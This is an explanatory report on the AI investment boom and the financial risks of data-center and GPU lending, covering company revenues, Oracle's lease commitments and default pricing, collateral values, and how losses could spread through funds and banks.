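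The BIS examined multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026 and found that they made up a sizable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue. The demand can still be real, since a chip maker sees its customers' plans before most people do and may invest in them because it expects them to succeed. But the customers' orders don't show whether that expectation is right.

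Circular financing could also delay signs of weakening demand. According to 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, the Fed thinks these financial ties might let large companies absorb losses in a downturn. A supplier that owns part of its customer has a reason to keep that customer in business, so orders could hold up for a while after the public stops buying more AI.

Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence against a bubble than their size suggests. They show that companies are spending enormous sums on data centers, but those companies still have to earn the money back.

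### Canals, railways and an expensive race

The BIS compares AI investment with the canal, railway and internet booms and the enthusiasm for electrification in the late 1920s, citing its speed, its scale and the hope of large productivity gains. All four earlier booms ended when investment fell, and each brought on a recession across the economy.

The BIS picked four booms that ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often heavy investment in a new technology turns out well, or the odds that it will for AI. The BIS's explanation of why companies might overbuild is more useful because it applies directly to AI.

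Many technology executives think only a few companies will dominate AI, which gives each company a reason to outspend the others. For example, if four companies each spent $60 billion competing for a market that would bring in $400 billion, they would spend $240 billion and gain $160 billion as a group. If each raised its spending to $90 billion to keep up, the market would be no bigger and the group's gain would fall to $40 billion. If the market turned out to be worth only $200 billion, the group would lose $40 billion at the lower level of spending and $160 billion at the higher one.

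The BIS model is similar but adds debt and investments between companies. As spending rises, the sector's total gain shrinks, and it can turn negative if AI raises productivity by only half as much as hoped and some investors withdraw. The model shows how a spending race can make a disappointment worse, but not that a disappointment is likely.

Shortages can have the same effect, because companies sign long contracts to secure scarce chips and electricity and still owe the money if demand later falls short. Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, when it updated its filing for a stock market listing. Kai Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending.

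Other BIS economists were less worried earlier in the year. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate." They added that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations, and that share prices reflected far more optimism about those companies than debt pricing did.

### What the Fed's survey can show

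The share of the Fed's market contacts who named AI as a risk to the financial system rose from 30 percent in November 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), to 50 percent in May 2026 and 87 percent in November. The surveys are small. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports 20 contacts for the May survey, so about ten people named AI then, compared with 20 in the autumn.

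The rise from 10 people to 20 is probably not due to chance, but the contacts are not a random sample of investors. They also named risks without saying how likely they were, and a contact who worried only about AI-driven cyberattacks would count toward the 87 percent. The survey is decent evidence that professionals have become more nervous about AI, but poor evidence that investment has outrun returns. The Fed gathered the answers in September and October, so they don't reflect the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in November or the report of OpenAI's stalled revenue.

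### Why John Williams doesn't see a bubble

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in an interview for Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (August 2026), "I don't see this as a bubble kind of situation." He thinks investors are trying to work out how large AI's benefits will be, a problem he called "almost intractable." Prices will swing as investors change their minds, which can happen even if nobody is being reckless.

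He also noted that the companies borrowing have high earnings, so he was not as worried about their debt "right now." Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November. A hyperscaler that has overbuilt can cover the loss with profits from its other businesses, unlike the builders in booms where most had no other business.

But those profits look better during a building boom than they will later. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $50 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years. Nvidia records the $50 billion as revenue immediately, while the hyperscaler records a cost of $10 billion a year. Excluding the cost of making the chips, the sale adds $40 billion to the two companies' combined pretax profits in the first year. The remaining $40 billion of the hyperscaler's cost reduces its profits over the next four years, whether or not anyone uses the chips.

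Williams's point about borrowing has also weakened since he made it. According to 樊, the Fed's November report says strong cash flow limited hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. His point never applied to the developers and neoclouds, which don't have large profits.

Other Fed officials quoted by Reuters were more concerned. Kansas City Fed president Jeff Schmid asked whether AI was becoming another industry that is "too big to fail." Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said the growth and amount of investment could look "very worrisome" on their own, but she pointed out that many commitments were still only announcements. Companies can cancel announced data centers before building them.

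Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the data-center boom with the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005. The data-center boom was less than half that size but was growing faster relative to the economy than housing had. Apollo helps finance AI chips, so it has an interest in the outcome.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue is the best evidence against a bubble, because most of it comes from customers outside the industry. A December 2025 essay from Sequoia Capital estimated that final customers spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone had quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. That was about twelve times its quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion a year earlier. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the revenue that Sequoia's David Cahn calculated the industry would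 need to justify its infrastructure spending less than doubled. Cahn wrote that "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth and that AI coding had made it clearer how data centers could pay for themselves.

That growth has started to slow. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144 percent, or $6.9 billion, in the second quarter and 47 percent, or $5.4 billion, in the third. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, but the loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

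OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20 percent below what OpenAI had expected. Revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

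*Annualized revenue* is what a company would take in over a year if it kept selling at its recent pace. A company that sells $4 billion in a month can report annualized revenue of $48 billion, even if the month was unusually good. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

Many news outlets reported in September that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, not a fall in sales. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The $70 billion figure restated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

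The larger figure suits Cahn's test better because it is closer to what customers paid. Anthropic's $68 billion and OpenAI's $70 billion add up to about $138 billion a year. At a 50 percent margin and a five-year life, the 2026 data centers need $300 billion a year in revenue, and those in Cahn's 2025 estimate need another $168 billion. The two companies therefore bring in a little under a third of the required $468 billion.

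This comparison overstates the shortfall, because many of the 2026 data centers have not opened yet, and Google, Microsoft and others sell AI too. Meta also uses AI to sell more advertising but doesn't report that income separately. The comparison is more useful for showing how much depends on growth. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 47 percent a quarter, as Anthropic's just did, it would reach $468 billion in less than a year. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take more than three years, and many of the chips would be old by then. At OpenAI's recent growth rate, combined revenue would never reach $468 billion.

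Two flat months at one company don't show that demand has run out. Competition is a more plausible cause than GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, which the Journal's sources partly blamed. OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it can't explain a stall that began around the end of September. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is gaining market share and that Anthropic has won many business customers. OpenAI says its advertising is growing rapidly and that the pace of its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter.

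If customers are merely switching between AI companies, AI investment as a whole could still pay off, but some lenders could lose money. Anthropic's success doesn't repay a bank that financed a campus for OpenAI. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. It has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

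### What would change the odds?

| What to watch | Would favor a bubble | Would favor the spending paying off |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending on AI, at all companies together | Stays flat for several quarters while construction continues | Grows faster than spending on data centers |
| Prices and use | Prices fall faster than use grows | Use grows enough to make up for lower prices |
| Price of short-term computing | Falls well below the price in long-term contracts | Stays high as new data centers open |
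| Who pays for orders | Suppliers finance a growing share | Customers pay from their own revenue |
| Hyperscalers' free cash flow | Stays negative after construction slows | Recovers around 2029, as S&P expects |

Prices and use currently favor the companies building data centers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Short-term computing also costs Anthropic "significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts, so data centers that are already open have customers waiting. This shortage is weaker evidence about demand in 2028, when many more data centers will be open.

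The next important figure is Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue, which it will have to publish now that its shares trade publicly. Another increase of $5 billion or more would suggest that OpenAI has mostly lost ground to a competitor. If Anthropic's revenue also stayed near $17 billion, and Google's AI sales did not make up the difference, customers' spending would have leveled off far below what the builders are counting on.

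## What would make these loans fail, and how much would lenders recover?

Whether a data-center loan fails depends partly on whether the building has electricity and the tenant keeps paying rent, so a loan can fail during an AI boom or survive a bust.

The hypothetical data center from earlier sections cost $10 billion. The developer put in $2 billion and borrowed the other $8 billion at 7 percent. Each year, the rent leaves $1 billion after running costs, and the loan payments come to $760 million.

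### Late power and local opposition

Construction loans are the most exposed to delay, because a data center earns no rent until it opens, while interest on its loan keeps building up. Once the developer has drawn the full $8 billion, each year of delay adds $560 million in interest. The loan's interest allowance usually lasts only until the planned opening date. After that, the contractor may owe damages if it caused the delay, and the developer has to pay the rest. If the developer runs out of money, the bank bears the shortfall.

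A long delay can also put the lease in doubt. If Oracle's force majeure claim at Project Jupiter in New Mexico succeeds, the developer may wait longer for rent while its interest bill grows.

Chips can also arrive late. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that their production depends on a few suppliers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, and that lenders might not be repaid in full if a data center opens with less computing power than its contracts assume. A shortage of chips or power would help data centers that are already running, since they would face less competition.

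Local opposition can stop a project altogether, as Maine's moratorium might have done had it not been vetoed. The lender's loss depends mainly on when the project stops. Before a project has its zoning and power approvals, a careful bank releases little money, and the developer bears the cost of land and engineering.

A later cancellation costs more. Suppose a court revokes the hypothetical project's permit after the developer has spent its own $2 billion and the first $1 billion of the bank's money. If the half-built site sells for $800 million, the developer loses its entire $2 billion and the bank loses $200 million, which is 20 percent of what it had lent and 2.5 percent of what it had promised to lend.

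Loans against undeveloped land carry more of this risk, because a site priced for a future data center may be worth little if the data center is never built. Loans to utilities are less exposed because the utilities' other customers help to repay them.

### A good tenant and a failed loan

A developer can default even if its tenant has never missed a payment, because it relies on new long-term debt to repay the construction loan. If the new lenders want 9 percent interest and a coverage ratio of 1.5, they will lend only about $6.1 billion against $1 billion of net rent. The developer owes $8 billion, so it would need the other $1.9 billion from another source.

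If the developer could not refinance, the bank would probably extend the loan rather than seize the building. If it did seize the building, it would have a good chance of getting all its money back. A buyer who wanted a 10 percent annual return would pay $10 billion for $1 billion of annual rent, and one who wanted 12.5 percent would pay $8 billion, which would still cover the debt. The developer would therefore lose money before the bank did, and a failed refinancing would hurt the bank less than the loss of a tenant.

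Investors can also withdraw before construction starts. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle's debt and spending commitments had led Blue Owl to back out of a $10 billion data center that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt was not a factor.

Loans could also fail if the lease ends before the debt is repaid. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that if hyperscalers need less computing power, they will move work from rented buildings into ones they own. Landlords would then lose even financially healthy tenants.

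After ten years, the hypothetical developer would still owe $5.2 billion. Suppose the tenant left and a new tenant's rent left only $600 million a year after operating costs. That would not cover the loan payments, but a buyer who wanted a 10 percent return would pay $6 billion for the building. The developer would lose most of its stake, and the lender could still recover everything. If buyers wanted 12 percent because of the building's age, they would pay only $5 billion, and the lender would lose $200 million. Insurers and bond investors bear more of this risk than banks because they hold most of the long-term debt.

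### From OpenAI's bills to a bank's loan

The most closely watched tenant is Oracle. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, Oracle pays rent to developers such as Vantage, and the developers use the rent to repay their lenders. A bank may therefore depend on OpenAI's payments even if it has no contract with OpenAI.

*Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (Ranganathan, Reuters, August 2026) reports that OpenAI accounts for almost half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle in future, and that Oracle has signed roughly $260 billion of data-center leases.

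The leases run for 15 to 19 years, but Oracle's customers sign up for five years at most. Andrew Chang, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk." If Oracle rented a campus for 15 years at $1 billion a year and sold the computing power for five, it would still owe $10 billion in rent when the customer's contract ended.

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, so the developer and its bank would be unaffected at first. Oracle could try to sell the computing power to someone else, and it has a large, profitable software business. It also had more than $37 billion of cash and similar assets this autumn, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), citing the rating agency Fitch.

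Oracle has less room for error than the other hyperscalers. By its own figures, it owes $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its annual *EBITDA* (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each owe less than one year's EBITDA. Once all the new leases have started, Oracle's rent would be roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year, if the $260 billion total is spread evenly over 15 to 19 years. That is about half of the roughly $30 billion in annual EBITDA that Oracle's figures imply, and the company would still have to pay interest and buy chips.

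Leasing also leaves Oracle with fewer assets it could use to raise cash. David Gonzales of the rating agency Moody's told Reuters that a company can't sell or borrow against data centers it doesn't own.

If Oracle went bankrupt, US bankruptcy law would let it abandon its leases and would limit what the developers, as landlords, could claim for future rent. The limit for each lease is one year's rent or the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. With 15 years left, a developer could claim two and a quarter years of rent and would probably receive only part of that, so its lenders would have to rely mainly on the building to recover their money.

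### How likely is Oracle to default?

The rating agencies consider an Oracle default unlikely. In July, S&P cut the company's rating to BBB-, one notch above *junk*, the market's name for ratings below investment grade (Stanciuc, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, 2026). On November 2, Moody's confirmed its Baa2 rating, one notch above S&P's, but kept a negative outlook, which means it may cut the rating (Eastmoney, *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*, 2026). Fitch confirmed the equivalent rating, BBB, on the same day with a stable outlook.

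Chang expects Oracle's debt to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA by S&P's measure, and S&P could downgrade Oracle if the ratio stays above 4.5. The ratio would reach 4.5 if EBITDA were about 2 percent lower than Chang forecasts. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that Oracle should already have lost its investment-grade rating. David Brown, whose firm Neuberger Berman owns Oracle bonds, believes Oracle is committed to keeping its investment-grade rating and will manage its debts accordingly.

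A downgrade of Oracle to junk could make a default more likely by raising the cost of new debt. It would also affect other borrowers, because the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan campus are linked to Oracle's rating. The developer's financing terms could worsen even if Oracle paid its rent on time.

Investors are more worried than the agencies. They can insure Oracle's debt with a *credit default swap*, a contract that pays out if Oracle defaults. On December 4, the annual price of five years of protection reached a record 384.87 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point), according to Markit data in Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). Insuring $10 million of debt at that price cost about $385,000 a year. The price in August was 215 basis points, already an 18-year high.

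The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose because of the reports that OpenAI was falling short of its revenue goal, even though OpenAI had not missed a payment to Oracle. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent the same day, and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), quoting The Guardian, describes a wider fall in technology shares.

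A rough formula turns the price into a chance of default. If investors expect to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, which is the usual assumption for this kind of debt, then:

Yearly chance of default ≈ 3.85% ÷ 60% ≈ 6.4%

Over five years, that adds up to about a 27 percent chance of default, which is probably too high as a forecast. Historically, only a few percent of companies with ratings like Oracle's have defaulted within five years. The price of protection includes a profit for sellers who take the risk, and heavy demand from banks that are hedging, not betting on a default, pushes it up further. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported last December that banks with Oracle-linked construction loans were buying swaps to protect themselves, and that trading had grown from $410 million to about $9.2 billion between comparable ten-week periods a year apart.

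The swaps pay those banks if Oracle defaults on its debt, but not if a campus has no power or a developer can't refinance.

### What is an empty data center worth?

A lender that takes over a data center usually gets the land, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. The tenant owns most of the chips and can take them when it leaves. The rest is worth a lot only if another company wants to use the site.

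A data center's resale value depends most on its electricity supply. A company in a hurry may pay well for a site that already has a grid connection, even if it has to replace the cooling system. An older building with too little power for modern racks is harder to sell.

The best location depends on what the next tenant wants to do. Companies can train AI models far from their customers, because a short delay in sending data makes little difference, but they need data centers closer to cities to answer users' questions quickly. A campus near an established hub such as Northern Virginia could attract both kinds of tenant, while a remote campus built for training might have only a handful of possible tenants. If one of them has just gone bankrupt, the others may not need more space.

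Lenders may also have to sell data centers when prices are low. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares of listed data-center landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much as the market. Lenders therefore can't count on the buildings to hold their value when technology companies are losing value.

### Do many data centers owe more than they are worth?

Gete and Mercader (2026), in *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, tried to measure this collateral directly. They started with an inventory of about 1,850 data centers across the US in November 2025 and selected the 550 with mortgage debt, which totaled about $113 billion. They valued each data center using the highest of up to three estimates: the government's tax assessment, the value of its basic rent, and the value of its land.

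Even so, 38.7 percent of the properties owed more than their estimated value. The median property owed about 60 percent of its value. (The average was 630 percent, but a few extreme cases explain that.)

Gete and Mercader mainly studied whether banks lend less carefully when they expect to sell the loans. They could not see which loans each bank had sold, so they scored banks by their balance sheets. Banks scored high if they had few loans relative to total assets and a lot of trading assets and repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans backed by securities. They classified the top fifth, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citibank and Wells Fargo, as likely to sell. Regional lenders such as Truist and PNC mostly fell into the other group.

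| | Banks likely to sell loans | Banks likely to keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 250 | 183 |
| Median debt per property | $148.7 million | $10.3 million |
| Median debt per square foot | $896 | $143 |
| Median debt as a share of estimated value | About 140 percent | About 40 percent |

These groups finance very different buildings, so Gete and Mercader adjusted for size, state, loan year, property taxes and type of tenancy. After these adjustments, properties financed by the first group still had about 3.5 times as much debt relative to their value as all the others. When they compared only similar properties financed by the two groups of banks, the ratio fell to between 2.1 and 2.5. The ratio was about 3.3 for loans backed by a single property, which suggests that large loans covering several buildings don't explain the result.

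This is worrying, but it does not show that nearly two-fifths of data centers are *underwater*, meaning that a sale would not repay their debt. All three estimates of value may be too low for a modern data center. Basic rent leaves out what some tenants pay for computing space and services, land prices reflect little of the value of a working power connection, and a tax assessment may predate much of the construction. The debt figure is also based on the original loan amount.

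The comparison between banks has a similar weakness. A building full of AI equipment has far more power and cooling per square foot than an ordinary one, and costs more to build. Gete and Mercader had no data on power capacity, so they couldn't adjust for it. If Wall Street banks finance most of the AI campuses, their loans would look large for the size of the building even if the banks checked every borrower carefully. The researchers also put all syndicated loans in the "likely to sell" group, and banks mostly syndicate their largest loans.

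This sample probably also misses some of the biggest recent deals. According to Mason's S&P data, lenders committed about $122 billion to data centers in 2025 alone, more than the sample's total debt.

Gete and Mercader did not observe defaults, so they can't say whether more indebted properties default more often. Their figures are more useful for thinking about recovery. If the debt on a property is 140 percent of its estimated value and the property sells for that estimate, the lender recovers 71 cents on the dollar. If the true value is 40 percent above the estimate and the property sells for that, the lender loses nothing.

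### How long does a GPU last?

Lenders to neoclouds have a harder problem, because their main collateral is chips. Van Nieuwerburgh compares these loans with aircraft leasing, in which investors own planes and collect rent from airlines. He thinks GPUs are riskier than planes because they become economically obsolete much sooner and their value depends on how AI models develop.

How long AI chips stay useful is in dispute. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last too long. Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years, while the companies were spreading the cost over five or six. The companies have also disagreed with each other. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its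 own assumption to five and a half.

A chip may have a longer useful life because it still works after a better one comes out. Its owner can move it from training new models to simpler jobs and keep it running as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and space. While computing power is as scarce as Anthropic found it in the third quarter of 2026, owners can find customers even for older chips.

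Both sides could be right, because a chip's working life is different from its resale value. Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, so its owner makes $1.50 an hour. If new chips push the rental price down to 80 cents, the owner still makes 30 cents an hour and should keep the old chip running. But its profit has fallen by 80 percent, and the price a buyer would pay for the chip has fallen by roughly as much. An accountant could fairly say that the chip has years left even though the lender's collateral has lost most of its value.

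Fast repayment is the lender's best protection. The table shows a neocloud that buys $1 billion of chips, borrows $800 million and repays $160 million a year. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips, if they lose 20 percent a year | Chips, if they lose 35 percent a year | Chips, if they lose 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 800 | 650 | 500 |
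| 2 | 480 | 640 | 423 | 250 |
| 3 | 320 | 512 | 275 | 125 |
| 4 | 160 | 410 | 179 | 63 |

If the chips lose 20 percent of their value each year, they will always be worth enough to repay the loan. If they lose 35 percent a year, a default after two years would cost the lender $57 million, or 12 percent of what it was owed. At 50 percent a year, the same default would cost $230 million, almost half of what it was owed. In every case, the neocloud's shareholders would lose their $200 million before the lender lost anything. A guarantee from a chip maker could reduce the lender's loss.

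### Putting a price on the risk

Banks combine the chance of default with the likely recovery in one formula:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Suppose the tenant in the invented data center fails soon after moving in. The developer finds a new tenant, but the new rent leaves only $600 million a year. The coverage ratio drops to $600 million ÷ $760 million = 0.79, and the developer defaults. A buyer who wants a 10 percent return pays $6 billion for the building. The developer loses its $2 billion, and the lenders lose $2 billion of their $8 billion, or 25 percent.

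If the chance of this happening is 5 percent, then:

5% × 25% × $8 billion = $100 million

A bank can afford an average loss of $100 million. If its own funding costs 5 percent, a loan at 7 percent earns it about $160 million in the first year before other expenses. But the bank's actual loss will be either nothing or something like $2 billion, which is why banks share such loans.

The result depends heavily on how much the building can earn and how much a buyer will pay for it. The table holds the chance of default at 5 percent and varies the other assumptions.

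| Net rent from the new tenant | Loss if buyers want 10 percent | Expected loss | Loss if buyers want 12 percent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million | $1 billion | $50 million | $2.2 billion | $108 million |
| $600 million | $2 billion | $100 million | $3 billion | $150 million |
| $400 million | $4 billion | $200 million | $4.7 billion | $233 million |

Legal costs and months without rent would add to these losses. A payment from the failed tenant's bankruptcy would reduce them.

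The probability of default is even less certain. If the tenant were Oracle and the loan failed whenever Oracle did, a historical default rate of 2 percent over five years would give an expected loss of $40 million. The 27 percent implied by the price of default insurance would give about $540 million. The true expected loss is probably between the two, which is a very wide range for a bank setting an interest rate.

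### What had gone wrong by December 2026

The problems made public by early December 2026 were delays and discounted sales rather than missed payments. No large bank loan for an AI data center was publicly known to be in default. Most of these loans were still too new for developers to have had to refinance them.

Project Jupiter came closest to failure, with its loans likely to sell for around 85 cents on the dollar. If an outdated interest rate explains 6.6 cents of the 15-cent discount, as in the earlier example, the other 8.4 cents reflect fear of default.

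The 8.4-cent discount implies about a one-in-three chance of default if lenders would lose 25 percent of their money, or about one in six if they would lose half. Both are far above the 5 percent in the invented example. But the price is a rough guide, because few of the loans had changed hands and some buyers already had as much Oracle exposure as they could take.

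## How could losses spread beyond the first lender?

When a borrower defaults, the damage can spread beyond its lender to other lenders and companies that share its customers, guaranteed its debts or own similar assets. With AI lending, this could happen in six main ways. Some would hurt banks directly, while others would first weaken investment funds, technology companies or the economy.

### One spending cut, many borrowers

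The Chicago Fed paper argues that a software company, a chipmaker, a data-center developer and a utility could all get into trouble together, so a bank that lends to all four may have spread its risk less than it appears. If AI software companies can no longer raise money from investors, they will cut their spending on infrastructure. The chipmakers, data centers and power companies that were relying on that spending may then struggle to repay their loans.

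If a technology company canceled $10 billion of new campuses, sellers of computing equipment would lose about $6.8 billion in orders, builders about $2.7 billion, and suppliers of power connections about $0.5 billion, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates for a typical campus.

At the average large bank, credit promised to energy and semiconductor companies equaled about 16 percent of tier 1 capital in late 2025, according to the Chicago Fed paper. At about a third of the banks, it was more than 20 percent. On average, the companies had borrowed an amount equal to about 5 percent of tier 1 capital.

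The paper calls a joint failure a *tail risk*, which it defines as an extremely rare loss, more than three standard deviations from the average. If bank losses followed a bell curve, a loss that bad would have about a 1 in 740 chance of occurring. The true odds are probably higher, because one event can hit all the linked borrowers, so their losses don't follow a bell curve. The paper doesn't estimate the true odds.

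It also describes a second trigger, in which AI models become so efficient that they need far fewer chips and less electricity. The researchers think that here too, software loans could go bad at the same time as chip and energy loans. That is plausible for neoclouds, which their software category probably includes, but less convincing for a software firm that rents its computing power, since its costs would fall.

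Share prices have already reacted to news of this kind. *All chips in!* (2025), an analysis by Bank of England staff, treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a new reasoning model in January 2025 as a natural experiment. Shares fell at many companies that supply the AI industry after the release. A year later, investors sold shares in makers of cooling systems after Nvidia announced that its Rubin chips would need less cooling. One announcement can lower the value of many companies at once, but a lower share price doesn't mean a company will miss its loan payments.

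The Chicago Fed's argument is weakest on utilities. If AI spending were cut, a typical utility would keep most of its revenue, because data centers use only a small share of US electricity. Developers with finished buildings would also keep collecting rent under existing leases. The cut would do the most damage to companies that had borrowed in expectation of future orders.

### Losses that return to the technology giants

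Many lenders to weaker borrowers rely on a large technology company's lease or guarantee. If the project earns less than expected, the technology company takes the loss. Suppose the company rents a data center for $1 billion a year and sells the computing power for $1.5 billion. If those sales halve to $750 million, the company loses $250 million a year before other costs. The developer still receives its rent and repays the bank.

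These promises protect banks at first. Banks would lose money only if the losses were too large for the technology company to cover, and that company may also owe them money.

The seven companies' off-balance-sheet commitments include $1.14 trillion in leases that have not begun and $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The companies' lease and purchase commitments are a bigger risk to them than their guarantees, which cost nothing unless another company fails. Microsoft has signed $329.1 billion of leases that have not begun, and it will owe that rent even if few customers want the computing power. Nvidia has promised $279 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity, which it may have to pay even if its sales fall.

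These sums are more manageable than they look because the payments are spread over many years. If the $1.14 trillion of leases ran for 15 years on average, the seven companies together would owe about $76 billion a year. Nvidia alone earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. Oracle is the company most likely to have trouble because its rent will be large relative to its earnings.

Losses could also start with large companies and spread to smaller ones. Hyperscalers and GPU makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud startups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), a report on a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr. Barr said that these stakes are a fairly small part of the investors' balance sheets but an essential source of money for the recipients. If a chipmaker stopped investing, it might lose very little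 itself, but a cloud startup that depended on its money could become unable to repay its bank.

### When a fund's investors want their money back

Private credit funds, business development companies and life insurers hold many of the riskier AI loans. Banks that lend to the funds are well protected at the start because the funds' investors take the first losses, but that protection can weaken if investors withdraw their money.

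Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of loans to data centers and neoclouds. Its investors put in $6 billion, and it borrowed the other $4 billion from banks, which will lend it up to 60 percent of its loans' value. The loans then lose 15 percent of their value, as they might if three in ten borrowers defaulted and repaid only half of what they owed. The investors lose $1.5 billion, a quarter of their money, and the banks lose nothing.

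The banks would lose money only if the loans lost more than 60 percent of their original value. The loans would then be worth less than the $4 billion the fund owes.

But the investors are now nervous, and some ask for $1.1 billion back. The fund borrows all of it from the banks, reaching its borrowing limit. It now owes $5.1 billion on loans worth $8.5 billion, and a further 40 percent fall in the loans' value would wipe out the investors' remaining stake. The banks would bear any losses beyond that.

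Next, other funds sell similar loans at low prices, and the value of this fund's loans drops by 10 percent. The fund is now over the 60 percent limit, so it sells $1.28 billion of loans to repay the banks. The table shows the fund at each stage, in billions of dollars.

| Stage | Value of the fund's loans | Owed to banks | Investors' stake | Further fall that would use up the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
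| Start | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60 percent |
| Loans lose 15 percent | 8.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 53 percent |
| Fund borrows to repay some investors | 8.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 40 percent |
| Prices fall 10 percent | 7.65 | 5.1 | 2.55 | 33 percent |
| Fund sells loans and repays banks | 6.38 | 3.83 | 2.55 | 40 percent |

The sales in the last row make the banks safer, but the fund has to find buyers for the loans. If it has already borrowed up to a limit of 60 percent of its loans' value, it has to sell $1.50 of loans for every $1 that value falls. If many funds sell at once, prices fall again, and every fund has to sell more.

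The banks lose money if the fund can't sell its loans in time. Suppose it finds no buyers after the withdrawals, and the loans end up worth only $4.5 billion. It owes the banks $5.1 billion, so they lose $0.6 billion. If nobody had withdrawn, the fund would have owed $4 billion and the banks would have lost nothing. The investors who left early got $1.1 billion out, and the banks took over part of their risk.

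Some funds already face withdrawals. According to 樊, the Fed's November report says that the prices of business development companies have fallen and that funds are still restricting withdrawals, with more money leaving than coming in. As 樊 summarizes it, the report does not link the outflows to AI loans. The ECB also warns that rising debt and withdrawal requests could leave investment funds short of cash.

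Real withdrawals would probably be slower than in the example. Funds of this type commonly limit withdrawals to 5 percent of the fund's value each quarter. The investors in the example have $4.5 billion left after the first loss, so they could withdraw about $225 million in the first quarter and would need more than a year to withdraw $1.1 billion. Many private credit funds don't allow early withdrawals at all. Investors in a publicly traded business development company can sell their shares only to other investors, so the company doesn't have to raise cash to pay them. But withdrawal limits can also give investors who expect a long wait a reason to ask for their money early.

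Life insurers are less likely to face a rush of withdrawals, since customers often pay a fee to cash in a policy early. But 樊 reports that the largest insurers have unusually high leverage, meaning their capital is small relative to their investments. If an insurer had $100 billion of investments and $8 billion of capital, a 2 percent loss on those investments would cost it a quarter of its capital. It might then stop buying data-center bonds. That would hurt banks even if the insurer owed them nothing, because developers use the money from those bonds to repay their construction loans.

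### Turning to banks when bond markets close

A company that can't sell bonds can still borrow from banks that have promised it credit. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, US companies drew heavily on their credit lines because other lenders had become hard to find.

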